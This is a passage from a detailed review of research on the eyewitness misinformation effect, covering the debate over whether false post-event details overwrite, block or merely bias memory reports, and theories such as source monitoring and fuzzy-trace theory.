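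Real witnesses may also have been drinking. In an experiment that Loftus and colleagues describe, people watched a video of a man stealing a woman's bag, some of them while drunk. A week later, when everyone was sober, those who had been drunk were more likely to accept false suggestions. But a meta-analysis found that drunk witnesses do not recall significantly more inaccurate details than sober ones. Both findings could be correct, because a person who remembers little may report few details until someone suggests some.

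Knowing a witness's abilities does not help much in judging whether she has absorbed a false detail. People who do better on intelligence tests are somewhat less susceptible, on average. But people with highly superior autobiographical memory, who can accurately recall ordinary days from years ago in detail, accepted misinformation as often as everyone else. Loftus and colleagues also report that people who accept misinformation are not much more likely to make errors on other false-memory tasks, and they doubt that a general test of suggestibility can show how a witness behaved in a different situation. Wigmore's objection that a court has to judge one particular witness therefore remains largely unanswered.

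### Is eyewitness memory reliable?

Psychologists who accept that false information can change what witnesses report still disagree about how far to trust witnesses in general. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory* (2018), John Wixted, Laura Mickes and Ronald Fisher compare memory to DNA evidence. A contaminated DNA sample can lead to a wrongful conviction, but nobody concludes that DNA testing is unreliable. They argue that memory is also reliable when it is uncontaminated and the police test it properly, whether in a lineup or in an interview.

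Wixted and colleagues argue that a witness's confidence is informative at the first proper test, when witnesses who are certain are usually right and those who hesitate are much more likely to be wrong. Confidence at trial is far less informative, because months of questioning and encouragement can raise it without improving the memory. They apply this to people whom DNA evidence cleared after a witness had identified them. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett studied the trial records in such cases and found that, in more than half of them, the witness had not been certain at first. These witnesses were confident by the time they faced the jury, and Wixted and colleagues blame the people who ignored their initial uncertainty.

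Kimberley Wade, Robert Nash and Stephen Lindsay replied to Wixted and colleagues in the same journal. They agreed that confident reports are usually accurate when memory is uncontaminated and the interview is good, and that psychologists had understated how reliable witnesses are. But they objected that Wixted and colleagues made such conditions sound normal. Psychologists don't know how often real interviews fall short of good practice, and a witness may pick up false information before speaking to any police officer.

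A witness's memory may be contaminated even before the first interview, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to rely on that interview. Participants in the ten-country study needed only one conversation to adopt details from their partners, and bystanders at an accident often start talking before the police arrive. Wixted and colleagues do not claim that a confident first statement is reliable after such a conversation, since they limit their argument to uncontaminated memories. The disagreement is mostly about how common contamination is, and no one has good figures on that.

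In *Regaining Consensus on the Reliability of Memory* (2020), Chris Brewin, Bernice Andrews and Laura Mickes argue more broadly that memory is malleable but essentially reliable, and that psychologists have exaggerated its failures. They challenge the claims that confidence is only weakly related to accuracy and that researchers can easily implant memories of entire childhood events that never happened. Loftus has vigorously defended the second claim. In the best-known experiment, about a quarter of participants came to remember all or part of a made-up childhood incident in which they were lost in a shopping mall. A combined analysis of eight such studies found a rate of about 30%.

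Andrews and Brewin later recoded the reports from an Irish repetition of the shopping-mall study and concluded that many of them might consist of real memories. Wade and colleagues answered that people always build false memories partly out of real experiences, so real details in a report do not make the event true. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene replied similarly. Both replies are right about the theory, but how researchers classify reports affects the measured rate of false memories. In one study, 70% of participants seemed to remember committing a crime as teenagers. Other researchers reclassified the reports by different criteria and counted 26% as false memories and another 43% as false beliefs, in which the person accepted that the event had happened but did not remember it.

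Some of these studies also used much more pressure than most witnesses face, with several interviews and a relative apparently vouching for the event. Henry Otgaar and colleagues showed in 2022 that such pressure is not always necessary. They asked people which events on a list they had experienced. Later, they took an event that a person had denied, which was losing their swimming trunks, and added it to the events the person had confirmed. Between 9% and 30% then falsely remembered it. But we can infer little from these figures about how often a witness takes a wrong color or a nonexistent weapon from a conversation. Brewin and colleagues' general claim that memory is reliable does not settle that question either, because a memory can be right about most of an event and wrong about the one detail that matters at trial.

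## Does a false detail change the memory or only the report?

The 1978 experiments did not settle whether a person who saw a stop sign but reports a yield sign still remembers the stop sign. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Loftus argued that the memory of the stop sign was gone. On this view, the yield sign from the questionnaire replaces the stop sign in the person's memory of the accident, much as saving a new version of a file destroys the old one. Psychologists call this overwriting, or destructive updating.

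Other psychologists thought the memory of the stop sign survived but the yield sign made it harder to retrieve. Both groups assumed the false detail affected the original memory. But experiments measure only what people report, as Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar acknowledged in *The Fate of Memory* (1985), so the idea that the false detail overwrote the memory is an inference from those reports.

### The guessing argument

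In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the misinformation effect does not show that a false detail changes the memory. The standard test asks participants to choose between the original detail and the suggested one, and it would produce the effect even if the false detail left every memory unchanged.

Let *p* be the share of people who remember the stop sign. As in the earlier guessing model, the control group's accuracy is

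*p* + (1 − *p*)/2.

In the misled group, suppose that everyone who remembered the stop sign still does. The others have no memory that conflicts with the questionnaire. Some share of them, *m*, remember that it mentioned a yield sign and choose that, and the rest guess. The misled group's accuracy is

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)/2.

Suppose 40% of people remember the sign they saw and the rest guess between two signs. The control group then scores 70%. If half of those who don't remember adopt the questionnaire's suggestion instead of guessing, the misled group scores 55%. This 15-point misinformation effect occurs without anyone losing a memory, because half of the people who adopted the suggestion would otherwise have guessed right.

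The same reasoning applies to scores below 50%, such as the misled group's 43% in the second 1978 experiment. The control group's 63% implies that about 27% remembered the sign. If a little over half of those who did not remember it adopted the yield sign, the misled group would score 43%.

McCloskey and Zaragoza also allowed for people who remember both signs but choose the questionnaire's because they trust the researcher's account more than their own. In the example, if a quarter of the people who remember the stop sign did this, the misled group's score would drop from 55% to 45%, even though their memories were intact. This is a form of the demand characteristics problem that the 1978 debriefing experiment tried to rule out.

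McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore changed the test. Their slides showed a maintenance man who comes to an office to repair a chair and steals a calculator and a $20 bill. In one version he uses a hammer, and the misled group then reads a narrative that calls the tool a screwdriver. The modified test offers only a hammer and a wrench. People who never noticed the tool and believe the narrative have to guess, because the screwdriver isn't an option. Those who remember the hammer but trust the narrative have no reason to prefer the wrench. The misled and control groups should then both score 70%, unless the narrative has damaged people's memory of the hammer.

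If the false detail has damaged memory, the misled group scores lower by *pd*/2, where *d* is again the share of memories lost. The table shows accuracy when 40% of people initially remember the tool and half of those with no memory of it adopt the suggestion.

| Group | Standard test | Modified test |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 70% | 70% |
| Misled, no memories lost | 55% | 70% |
| Misled, a quarter of memories lost | 47.5% | 65% |

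On the standard test, misled people did worse than controls, as in Loftus's experiments. On the modified test, McCloskey and Zaragoza found no statistically significant difference in any of their six experiments. The scores, listed in Payne and colleagues' meta-analysis, average 74.5% for control items and 71.5% for misled items. Accuracy was 5 to 7 points lower on misled items in four experiments and 2 and 4 points higher in the other two. McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that no evidence showed that misleading information impairs memory.

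### How much the modified test can miss

In their reply, Loftus and colleagues accept that choosing the suggested item on a standard test does not by itself show that a person's memory has changed. They still think the standard test is the right one for finding out whether people adopt a suggestion. They object that the modified test is too insensitive to detect small losses in memory.

A series of nonsignificant results is compatible with a small but real loss of memory. An experiment needs nearly 1,400 answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 65%. Under the guessing model, McCloskey and Zaragoza's average gap of 3 points would mean that the narrative destroyed about 12% of the memories people would otherwise have had.

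One remedy is to offer more choices. With four options instead of two, a person who has lost the memory guesses correctly only a quarter of the time, so three quarters of the loss appears in the scores rather than half. Participants can also bet 100 points across the options. Someone fairly sure of the hammer might give it 70 points and the other three tools 10 each, while someone with no idea would give each tool 25. William Benzing used this kind of test in an honors thesis at the University of Washington and found that misled people did worse on both the original and the modified procedure, though the effect was much smaller on the modified one. Loftus and colleagues took this to mean that bias among people who had never encoded the tool explains a substantial part of the standard effect, but not all of it.

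Loftus and colleagues also argued that a choice between a hammer and a wrench is a poor test both for people who remember the hammer and for people whose memory has become a mixture of hammer and screwdriver. Their evidence for such blends is strongest for color. In experiments that Loftus published in 1977, people saw a green car drive past an accident, and some later learned that it was blue. When asked to pick the car's color from a wheel of 30 strips, the misled people tended to choose blue or a bluish green. McCloskey and Zaragoza could answer that someone who remembers both colors might deliberately pick one in between. Loftus and colleagues doubted this because people were so sure of their choices. That certainty is evidence against a deliberate compromise, but a person can sincerely believe in the wrong color while some memory of the green remains.

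The two sides also disagree about an experiment by Weinberg, Wadsworth and Baron. Participants saw a yellow yield sign, read about a stop sign and then chose between a yellow and a red yield sign. Misled people did worse than controls, although the stop sign was not an option. Loftus and colleagues interpreted the red yield sign as a blend of the two signs. McCloskey and Zaragoza called it an "unfortunate choice of items", because stop signs are red and anyone who had simply accepted the stop sign from the text would lean towards the red option. Both explanations predict the same choices, so the experiment can't show which is right.

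Payne and colleagues pooled 44 modified-test comparisons, of which 14 had shown a significant effect in the original publications and 30 had not. Average accuracy was 75.8% for control items and 71.7% for misled items, a difference too consistent to be due to chance. On the guessing model, this gap means that misleading information left about one in six of the people who would have remembered the detail unable to recognize it.

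That average combines widely varying results from different research groups. In five of the 44 comparisons, from experiments on children by Stephen Ceci, Michael Toglia and their colleagues, the gap averages 16 points. In thirteen from Carla Chandler, whose materials were quite different from the office theft, it averages about 4. In the remaining 26, which include all of McCloskey and Zaragoza's, it averages less than 2. The evidence for memory loss in adults who watch an ordinary staged event is therefore weaker than the pooled result suggests, although the loss is more common in comparisons with a delay of a day or more.

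Accuracy may also be too crude a measure. When Donders, Schooler and Loftus repeated McCloskey and Zaragoza's procedure in 1987, they too found no difference in accuracy on the modified test, but misled people and controls differed greatly in how long they took to answer. So the false detail affected how people retrieved the answer, even when they chose correctly.

The two accounts also make opposite predictions about how the effect changes as more people remember the detail. If the effect comes from people who had no memory of the detail and adopted the suggestion, it should shrink, because on the standard test it equals (1 − *p*)*m*/2, where *p* is the share of people who remember the detail and *m* is the share of the rest who adopt the suggestion. If it comes from lost memories, it should grow. The effect tends to be larger when control accuracy is higher, which favors lost memories,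 but only weakly, because control accuracy is also used to calculate the effect.

### One question for each brand

Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, avoided forcing a choice. Seventy-two Stanford students saw McCloskey and Zaragoza's slides, which included a can of soda and a magazine. They then read a narrative that misnamed one of these and mentioned the other only as "soft-drink" or "magazine", so that each student was misled about one item and served as a control for the other. Finally, they marked 32 statements about the slides as true or false and rated their confidence in each answer. Three of the statements concerned the soda, one for each brand. The researchers rotated the brands, but for a student who saw Coke and read about 7-Up, Sunkist was the new one. These are the percentages who said they had seen each brand:

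| Brand | Control | Misled |
|---|---|---|
| The one they saw (Coke) | 65 | 43 |
| The one in the narrative (7-Up) | 24 | 62 |
| A new one (Sunkist) | 24 | 24 |

Both 7-Up and Sunkist were new to the control group, so the figure of 24 applies to both. Misled students were more likely to accept the brand they had read about than the one they had seen. Tversky and Tuchin concluded that the misleading information did affect memory for the original detail.

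Tversky and Tuchin considered Zaragoza and McCloskey's alternative explanation, that a student who remembers only the 7-Up from the narrative may reject Coke because she assumes there was a single can. They thought few people would reason like that in a long true/false test, particularly about an office cluttered enough to hold several cans, but their own figures make the explanation more plausible. Among controls, only 14% of those who accepted the real brand also accepted a new one, compared with 43% of those who rejected the real brand. One would expect this difference if people who remember one brand tend to rule out others.

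We can test the suggestion with the same guessing arithmetic. Suppose that 39% of students remembered Coke and rejected every other brand, and that the rest said yes to any brand 43% of the time. This reproduces the control results almost exactly. Now suppose that the narrative persuaded about 85% of the students with no memory that the can was 7-Up, so that they rejected Coke and Sunkist. Acceptance of Coke would fall to 43%, as it did, with no memory lost. But acceptance of Sunkist should also have fallen, to about 4%, and it stayed at 24%. The narrative made students less willing to accept the brand they had seen but not one they hadn't, which is hard to explain without some effect on their memory of Coke.

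Robert Belli published a similar experiment in the same year, except that he asked about either the original item or a new one, never both. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) compare this to a police officer who asks a witness either "Did you see a hammer?" or "Did you see a wrench?", so the witness cannot compare her answers. Misled people again accepted the original item less often than controls. They were also better at rejecting the new item, which fits Zaragoza and McCloskey's account, since someone who has accepted the suggested screwdriver will also reject the wrench. But if accepting the suggestion were the only effect, misled people should gain as much accuracy on the new item as they lose on the original. They lost more than they gained, and Belli concluded that people both accept misinformation and suffer interference from it. Zaragoza and McCloskey replied to both papers, maintaining that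 nobody had demonstrated impaired memory.

Tversky and Tuchin also tried to explain why the modified test had found no effect. They argued that in a choice between Coke and Sunkist, knowing that you did not see Sunkist is as good as knowing that you saw Coke, and misled students rejected Sunkist as well as controls did. But this doesn't fully explain the result. If each student who accepted only one of the two brands had chosen it, and the others had guessed, about 60% of the misled students and 70% of the controls would have picked Coke. That 10-point gap is about three times the one McCloskey and Zaragoza found. Some students who denied seeing Coke could apparently still have picked it once 7-Up was not an option, so lost memory doesn't explain all of the drop from 65% to 43%.

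These students also did not seem to be knowingly going along with the narrative. Three people claimed at the debriefing to have noticed discrepancies, but only one had noticed a conflict between the slides and the narrative. Tversky and Tuchin replaced all three. Misled students who wrongly said they had seen the suggested brand rated their confidence at 3.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 for those who correctly rejected it and 3.8 for controls who correctly recognized the real brand. Wixted and colleagues defended confidence as a guide to accuracy only for uncontaminated memories, and these figures show why that limit matters.

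### Erased, blocked or unstable

A false detail could affect the original memory without overwriting it. Under coexistence, the mind stores both the stop sign and the yield sign. The yield sign may then come to mind first and block retrieval of the stop sign. Or the person may be able to retrieve both but misjudge which one she saw, which is a failure of source monitoring.

Research on word lists has long suggested that older and newer memories can coexist. In a typical experiment, people learn one word for each cue, then a second word for the same cue, and their recall of the earlier words suffers. When Barnes and Underwood asked for both answers in 1959, some people gave both, some gave one and some gave neither, although all of them had learned both. Tversky and Tuchin see the same pattern in their soda can results. Of the misled students, 19% said they had seen both the real and the suggested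 brand, compared with about 10% of controls who accepted the real brand and a new one. The difference suggests that a minority of students kept a record of both. It does not show what happened in the 43% who accepted only the suggested brand, some of whom may never have noticed the can.

Forcato, Fernandez and Pedreira (2013), in *The Role and Dynamic of Strengthening in the Reconsolidation Process*, describe a newer theory in which a reminder can return a settled memory to an unstable state. The memory then takes time to settle again, a process known as reconsolidation, which can strengthen it but can also let in new information. Applied to testimony, the theory revives a limited form of overwriting, in which a false detail would alter the original memory only if it arrived soon after the witness had recalled the event.

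Schwabe and Wolf (2009), in *New Episodic Learning Interferes with the Reconsolidation of Autobiographical Memories*, found a similar effect in people's memories of their own lives. Participants recalled neutral and emotional experiences and then immediately memorized a story. A week later, they remembered the neutral experiences less well. People who learned the story without first recalling anything did not show this loss, and memory for the emotional experiences was unaffected in both groups. But the story contained no false details about those experiences, so this is evidence of forgetting, not of a false detail replacing a true one.

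In 2013, Jason Chan and Jessica LaPaglia applied to eyewitness research the idea that recalling a memory leaves it open to change until it settles again. Their participants watched a film, and some of them recalled it before receiving an account with altered details. Those participants were later worse at recognizing the original details, but the others showed no such impairment. The impairment also disappeared when the altered account came two days after the recall, which fits the theory if the memory had settled again by then.

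Later work has made this harder to rely on. *Behavioural reconsolidation interference not observed in a within-subjects design* (2022) reports six experiments, three on recognizing single items, one on recognizing pairs and two on recalling stories. Each participant went through every condition, so differences between conditions could not arise merely because separate groups tried to remember in different ways. A reminder before the new learning made no difference in any experiment. These experiments did not repeat Chan and LaPaglia's procedure, so they count against reconsolidation as a general explanation more than against that particular result.

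The theory also implies that an early memory test should reactivate the memory and so make witnesses more open to false details. An earlier version of *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, covering 432 studies, found that testing people after the event did not significantly change the size of the misinformation effect.

According to *Is Reconsolidation a General Property of Memory?* (2021), the consistent evidence for reconsolidation comes from learned fear reactions, and it remains controversial whether the process applies to declarative memory, which people can put into words. In one experiment, a drug that participants took after retrieving a fear memory removed their startle reaction but left them just as sure that something unpleasant was coming. Testimony depends on declarative memory, so a result about startle reactions provides little evidence about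 testimony.

### Betting and a reversed order

In the most recent attempt to sort out these explanations, Wiechert and colleagues, including Loftus, ran three online experiments. In the replication, participants watched the video-game car accident in one session and, in the other, read statements that supposedly came from other witnesses. The statements gave the correct traffic sign, the wrong one or none, and people then chose between two signs. If McCloskey and Zaragoza are right, misled people's lower accuracy on this test cannot show what happened to their memories.

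The next experiment addressed demand characteristics. It kept the procedure but offered four options and had participants bet points according to their confidence, much as Benzing had done. Betting gives people a reason to report what they believe rather than what they think the researcher wants. The misinformation effect was smaller but did not disappear, and Wiechert and colleagues conclude that demand characteristics contribute to the effect but are not its only cause.

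This is good evidence that misled people are not just trying to please the experimenter. It is weaker evidence that their memories changed, because people can bet on a detail they honestly took from another witness. Someone who never noticed the sign but read that it was a yield sign should bet her points on the yield sign, since that is the best information she has.

The smaller effect is also difficult to interpret. In the earlier example, 40% remember the sign and half of the others adopt the suggestion. If the suggested sign is one of four options, controls score 55% and misled people 47.5%, so the gap is 7.5 points instead of 15. Offering four options therefore halves the effect of adoption even if nobody is trying to please the researcher, whereas an effect that comes from lost memories is larger with four options than with two. The shrinkage suggests that adoption by people without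 a memory of the sign is a substantial part of the standard effect, but we can't tell how much of the change came from the betting.

In their last experiment, Wiechert and colleagues reversed the order, so that people received the misleading information before the event. If a newer memory overwrites or blocks an older one, people should now remember the sign in the video, because they saw it last. On an activation-based theory, both signs stay in memory and people report whichever is more active, often the suggested one, so some of the misinformation effect should remain. The two-option test showed no misinformation effect, and Wiechert and colleagues take this as support for overwriting or blocking over activation.

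They add that the result may come from the order itself. Someone who has just read about a yield sign may watch the video more attentively at the corner, see a stop sign and discard the statement. The video is also fresher in her mind at the test, so its sign may be more active, in which case an activation theory would predict the same result. The experiment's failure to find an effect does not show that there was none. Nor can the experiment separate overwriting from blocking, because both predict that people will report the later sign.

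*Memory on trial* (2024), a University of Amsterdam doctoral thesis that includes this work, reports increased support for a single-trace mechanism, in which new information overwrites the original memory. The journal article treats blocking as an equally good explanation, and the reversed-order experiment supports this more cautious reading.

McCloskey and Zaragoza were right that the standard test cannot show that a memory has changed, and most researchers who disagreed with them about the rest accepted that much. Part of the misinformation effect comes from people who never stored the original detail, or had already forgotten it, and relied on the only source they had. The pooled modified tests and the soda experiment make it likely that false details also leave some people less able to recognize what they saw, though in adults the loss is usually small. Nobody has shown that the original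 memory is destroyed. As Loftus and colleagues acknowledged in 1985, an intact record might always remain that no test has reached, so failing to find it proves little. If someone later recognizes the stop sign, though, her memory of it was not erased.

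## Why do people believe they saw a detail they were only told about?

A person who relies on the questionnaire because she doesn't remember the stop sign may still know that the yield sign came from the questionnaire. Other people sincerely say they saw it. For that to happen, a person must take in the false detail without rejecting it, remember it, and later mistake it for part of the event. Psychologists have separate theories about different parts of this process.

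### Missing the conflict

Tousignant, Hall and Loftus (1986), in *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information*, proposed that people's memories are more likely to change if they don't immediately notice that new information conflicts with what they remember. Noticing such a conflict is called discrepancy detection. The proposal would explain why the wording of a misleading question matters. In a 1981 experiment by Loftus, people were more likely to report a nonexistent mustache if they were asked whether the tall intruder with the mustache had said anything to the professor than if they were asked whether the mustache was light or dark brown. This may be because the second question made them think about the mustache itself.

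Tousignant and colleagues showed 180 students 24 slides in which a man bumps into a woman, helps her pick up her shopping and steals her wallet. The students then read an account of the theft on a computer, one sentence at a time, and were told they were judging a graduate student's writing. Half of them read an account that got seven details wrong. On a two-choice test, these students answered wrongly about those details 44% of the time, compared with 29% in the control group.

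The researchers also timed the reading, and slower readers made fewer mistakes on a second test that asked where each detail had come from. Students who wrongly said five of the false details had been in the slides had spent an average of 7.6 seconds on each sentence that contained one, while students who made that mistake only once had spent 10.1 seconds. But reading time accounted for only about 6% of the differences between misled students on that test, and on the two-option test the link could have been due to chance.

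People who read slowly may also be more careful in general, so in later experiments the researchers told students how fast to read. The account now contained one false detail, that the victim's red-haired friend had black hair. When an experimenter asked whether they had noticed any discrepancies, 11% of the 45 students told to read slowly mentioned the hair, and none of the 45 told to read quickly did. In a final experiment with 180 students, 63% of the slow readers later chose the right hair color, compared with 48% of the fast readers.

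These results suggest that scrutiny protects people, but conscious noticing may not be the only reason. If the 11% who noticed would all have chosen the wrong color otherwise, noticing would raise accuracy by 11 percentage points. If they would have guessed, it would raise accuracy by about half as much. The actual gain was 15 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points. Some students may have noticed the conflict but not mentioned it because they thought their job was to judge the writing. Slow reading may also help in some other way.

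A person can remember the original detail and still not notice that a later account contradicts it. In the first experiment, 74% of the control group chose the right hair color, which on the usual guessing model means that about half remembered it. Yet roughly nine in ten slow readers said nothing about the black hair. To notice the conflict, students had to recall the friend's red hair while reading, and the task did not prompt them to.

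Tousignant and colleagues expected people to be most easily misled when they pay moderate attention to an inaccurate account, enough to store the false detail but not enough to notice that it is wrong. Studies of alcohol fit this prediction. Loftus reported in her 2005 review that people who only believe they have been drinking are more easily misled, possibly because they check the information less. But Loftus and colleagues note that drinking after the event can make people resist misinformation, presumably because they take in less of it.

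### Blatant falsehoods

If noticing a conflict protects people, an obvious falsehood should not mislead them and might make them suspicious of the rest of the account. Loftus reported both results in 1979. Her participants saw a thief steal a red wallet, and very few accepted a later account that called it brown. Those who read about the brown wallet were also less likely to accept subtler false details. Researchers often cited this as evidence that noticing one falsehood works like a warning.

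O'Donnell and Chan (2025), in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*, found no earlier replication of this protective effect, so they attempted one. They published it as a Registered Report, so the journal reviewed their plan before they had results. In their first experiment, everyone read four subtle false details, and some people also read a blatant one. In the second, they replaced the slides with a video and gave some participants a memory test before the account.

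O'Donnell and Chan reproduced neither of Loftus's results. People were not immune to the blatant detail, and reading it did not reliably protect them from the other false details. They also analyzed the data in many ways, because the choice of method can determine whether an effect appears. Most of these analyses showed no significant benefit from the blatant detail. Both experiments had high statistical power, so a sizable benefit would probably have shown up.

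The failed replication undermines a popular argument for discrepancy detection but does not refute the principle. O'Donnell and Chan's participants may have overlooked the blatant contradiction, or they may have noticed it and believed the account anyway. In a published comment, *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?*, Loftus (2025) treats the result as a sign that even blatant misinformation can influence people.

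People sometimes notice that an account conflicts with their own memory and accept the account because they trust it more, as Loftus and Hoffman describe. Schooler and colleagues (1986), in *Qualities of the unreal*, cite research in which people resisted false details better when the details came from an unreliable source.

People who do trust their own memory may even benefit from noticing a falsehood. As the title of the Association for Psychological Science's *Detecting Misinformation Can Improve Memory Later On* indicates, some people who spot a false detail remember the original better later. Part of this benefit may be due to selection, because people who remember the original well are the most likely to spot the error.

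### Keeping the false detail

Yoko Okado and Craig Stark used brain imaging in the neck-and-arm experiment that Loftus described. They found that people's brain activity while watching the theft, and while receiving the false version, predicted whether they would later be misled. So whether people are misled depends partly on how they process both, before anyone tests their memory.

The misled students in the wallet-theft experiment also did not seem to be struggling with a conflict by the time of the test. We would expect them to hesitate if they were weighing a tavern sign they remembered seeing against a restaurant sign they had read about. But they answered the two-option questions about as quickly as the control group (7.4 seconds against 7.6) and the questions about sources more quickly, and they were more confident in their wrong answers.

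### Mistaking where the detail came from

When a detail comes to mind, a person has to judge where it came from, a process called source monitoring. In *Source Monitoring*, Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) argued that a memory usually has no label stating its origin, so people infer the origin from the memory's qualities. They applied this general theory to eyewitness testimony, among other subjects. An encyclopedia article, also titled *Source Monitoring*, gives the example of deciding whether one saw the defendant with a knife at the crime scene or only heard about the knife later.

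Memories of things people have seen tend to contain more color, shape and other sensory detail, and more information about the time and place. Memories of things people imagined or worked out tend to contain less of this and more traces of their thinking. People usually judge a memory's origin quickly, from its general character. They can also reason about it more slowly, for example by realizing that they could not have seen the knife from where they were standing.

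Schooler and colleagues compared descriptions of a yield sign by people who had seen it and people who had only had it suggested to them. On average, descriptions of the suggested sign were longer and contained fewer sensory details, more phrases such as "I think I saw" and more remarks about the person's own reasoning. But many of them still contained sensory details, so Loftus considers it extremely difficult to tell from a single description whether the memory is real.

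Imagining a detail makes its source harder to judge. Suppose a woman pictures a yield sign at the corner as she reads about it. She did see the corner, so the imagined sign now has a shape and a place in a scene she remembers. If she pictured it without effort, she may not remember doing so. A week later, her memory of the sign has many of the qualities of a memory of something she saw.

In 2001, Sarah Drivdahl and Maria Zaragoza asked some people to describe what a suggested object had looked like or where it had been. These people were more likely to say later that they had seen it than those who weren't asked. Loftus and colleagues report that people who tend to think in images and become absorbed in their own thoughts accept misinformation more readily.

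### Asking people for the source

If many errors come from careless judgments about where a detail came from, asking people directly about its source should prevent some of them. In 1989 Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson had people look at a picture and then read a description that mentioned things not in it. People who were asked to say yes or no to whether each item had been in the picture showed the misinformation effect. The effect disappeared among people who were asked whether each item came from the picture, the text, both or neither. People taking a yes/no test can say yes because an item feels familiar, whereas the source test gave them a reason to consider why it felt familiar.

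Nuest (1993), in *And That's the Way It Was?*, pointed out that Lindsay and Johnson had presented the misleading text right after the picture, whereas real witnesses may testify years later. Another limitation is that misled students in the wallet-theft experiment still wrongly attributed 30% of the false details to the slides, compared with 23% for the control group, even when they had to say whether each detail came from the slides, the account, the earlier test or nowhere.

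The 7-point difference is about half the 15-point difference on the two-option test. But the tests differed in more than their instructions. A person who remembers nothing has to guess on the two-option test, while on the source test she can say that she never saw the item. The students had also just read the false options on the first test, which may have made the source harder to judge.

Two other objects in the account had not appeared in either the slides or the first test. Of the misled students, 24% said they had seen a display of shoes in the slides and 32% said green vegetables, compared with 8% of the control group for each. So asking people for the source does not always eliminate the effect. Training them to think about sources may not help either. Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025) found in *Trained but still tricked* that such training did not reduce false memory reports.

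Lindsay and Johnson also had people read a misleading description of a scene before they saw it, and people still reported suggested items as part of the scene. The description could not have damaged a memory that had not yet formed, so the effect must have another cause, such as confusion about the source. *Avoiding Misinformation* (Abeles and Morton, 1999) later used this design in an experiment with 48 people.

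Wiechert and colleagues found no effect with this order, but a fresh memory of the real sign could have been enough to choose correctly on their two-option test. On a yes/no test, a person can accept an extra item from the description without rejecting anything she saw, so the two results may be compatible.

### Remembering, believing and going along

A witness who says there was a yield sign may remember seeing it, may believe it was there because someone told her, or may be giving the answer she thinks the questioner wants.

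In 1990 Lindsay devised a test that gave people a reason not to report the false detail. Participants saw slides of the office theft and listened to a misleading account of it. Before the test, he told them truthfully that any answer they remembered from the account was wrong. Participants who knew that the screwdriver came from the account should therefore have left it out, even if they had believed the account or wanted to please the researcher.

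Some participants received the account soon after the slides, under similar circumstances, and took the test two days later. They still reported some of the suggested details as things they had seen. Others received the account two days after the slides, just before the test and under different circumstances, and were largely able to leave the suggested details out. This is good evidence that some people do mistake the source of a detail, and that they do so mainly when the event and the account are hard to tell apart.

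Zaragoza and Sean Lane ran a series of experiments in 1994 to test whether people who report a suggested detail remember seeing it or only believe it was there. According to Loftus, they asked very specific questions about the source of each item. They concluded that people do sometimes come to remember seeing things that were only suggested to them, but that the effect varies in size and is not inevitable.

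People can also correctly remember reading a detail and still wrongly believe they saw it. In a 1998 study by Philip Higham, 22% of responses placed the suggested item in both the event and the misleading account, and 17% placed it in the event alone. People were less likely to place it in the event alone when they were tested soon after the account. A witness who knows that a newspaper mentioned a yield sign may therefore still be wrong that she saw it too. Loftus's summary of this study gives no rate for a control group, so we can't tell from it how many of these answers the misinformation caused.

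### Meeting the detail more than once

In 1996 Karen Mitchell and Zaragoza showed people a film of a burglary and police chase, then asked questions that introduced false details either once or three times. Three mentions produced a larger misinformation effect than one. According to Loftus and colleagues, the effect was larger still when the repeated misinformation came in different forms. However, later work suggests that hearing a false detail from several sources misleads people no more than hearing it equally often from one.

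The misinformation effect grows when a suggested detail is repeated, and source monitoring can explain why. Each repetition makes the detail more familiar and gives people another chance to picture it, and several mentions are harder to trace to one questionnaire. From discrepancy detection alone, we might expect a smaller effect, because repetition also gives people more chances to notice that the detail conflicts with their memory.

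Zaragoza and Mitchell also found that repeating a suggestion made people more likely to say they specifically remembered seeing the suggested item, rather than only believing it had been there. Confirming feedback from an interviewer can strengthen false memories too.

### Exact details and gist

Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna proposed a different account, called fuzzy-trace theory. They argue that people store two kinds of memory of an experience at the same time. A verbatim trace records the exact details, such as the red, eight-sided sign, and a gist trace records the general meaning, such as a traffic sign at the corner. Verbatim traces fade faster. If, for example, half of the verbatim traces disappeared every two days and half of the gist traces every two weeks, about 9% of people would still remember the exact sign after a week, while about 71% would remember the gist.

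A yield sign fits the gist "a traffic sign at the corner", so someone who has lost the exact image has no clear reason to reject it. If she also has a fresher verbatim trace of the yield sign from reading about it, she may mistake that trace for the detail she has lost. The University of Bristol's *The suggestibility effect* describes a further difference between fuzzy-trace theory and the source monitoring account. Fuzzy-trace theory treats memory for an experience's origin as separate from memory for the experience itself, so the origin can fade on its own, and a person may remember the yield sign clearly but not remember reading about it. The source monitoring account attributes the error mainly to the judgment she makes from whatever she remembers.

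Fuzzy-trace theory and source monitoring often predict the same thing, because a faded memory also gives people less information for judging its source. Age provides a clearer test. Young children are usually more open to misinformation than adults, which fits source monitoring if they are worse at judging where a memory came from. But Brainerd, Reyna and Stephen Ceci reviewed research in 2008 showing that adults sometimes form more false memories than children, particularly when the error depends on connecting things by meaning. Someone who hears "bed", "pillow" and "dream" may remember hearing "sleep", and adults make that connection more readily. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts this reversal, which source monitoring alone does not explain.

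It is hard to predict from fuzzy-trace theory which false details people will believe they saw. A yield sign fits the memory of someone who remembers only "a traffic sign", but not the memory of someone who remembers "a sign that made the car stop". Both are reasonable descriptions of the gist, so unless researchers establish which one people stored, either result is consistent with the theory.

None of the three explanations fully accounts for why false details make people worse at remembering the original ones. Discrepancy detection concerns whether people accept a false detail, not what then happens to the memory it contradicts. Confusion about the source can explain why someone thinks she saw a screwdriver, but not why she then has trouble choosing between a hammer and a wrench. In Lindsay's 1990 experiment, people recalled fewer of the original details when the later account had contradicted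 them, even in the condition where they could largely keep the false details out of their answers.

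## What happens when days or weeks pass?

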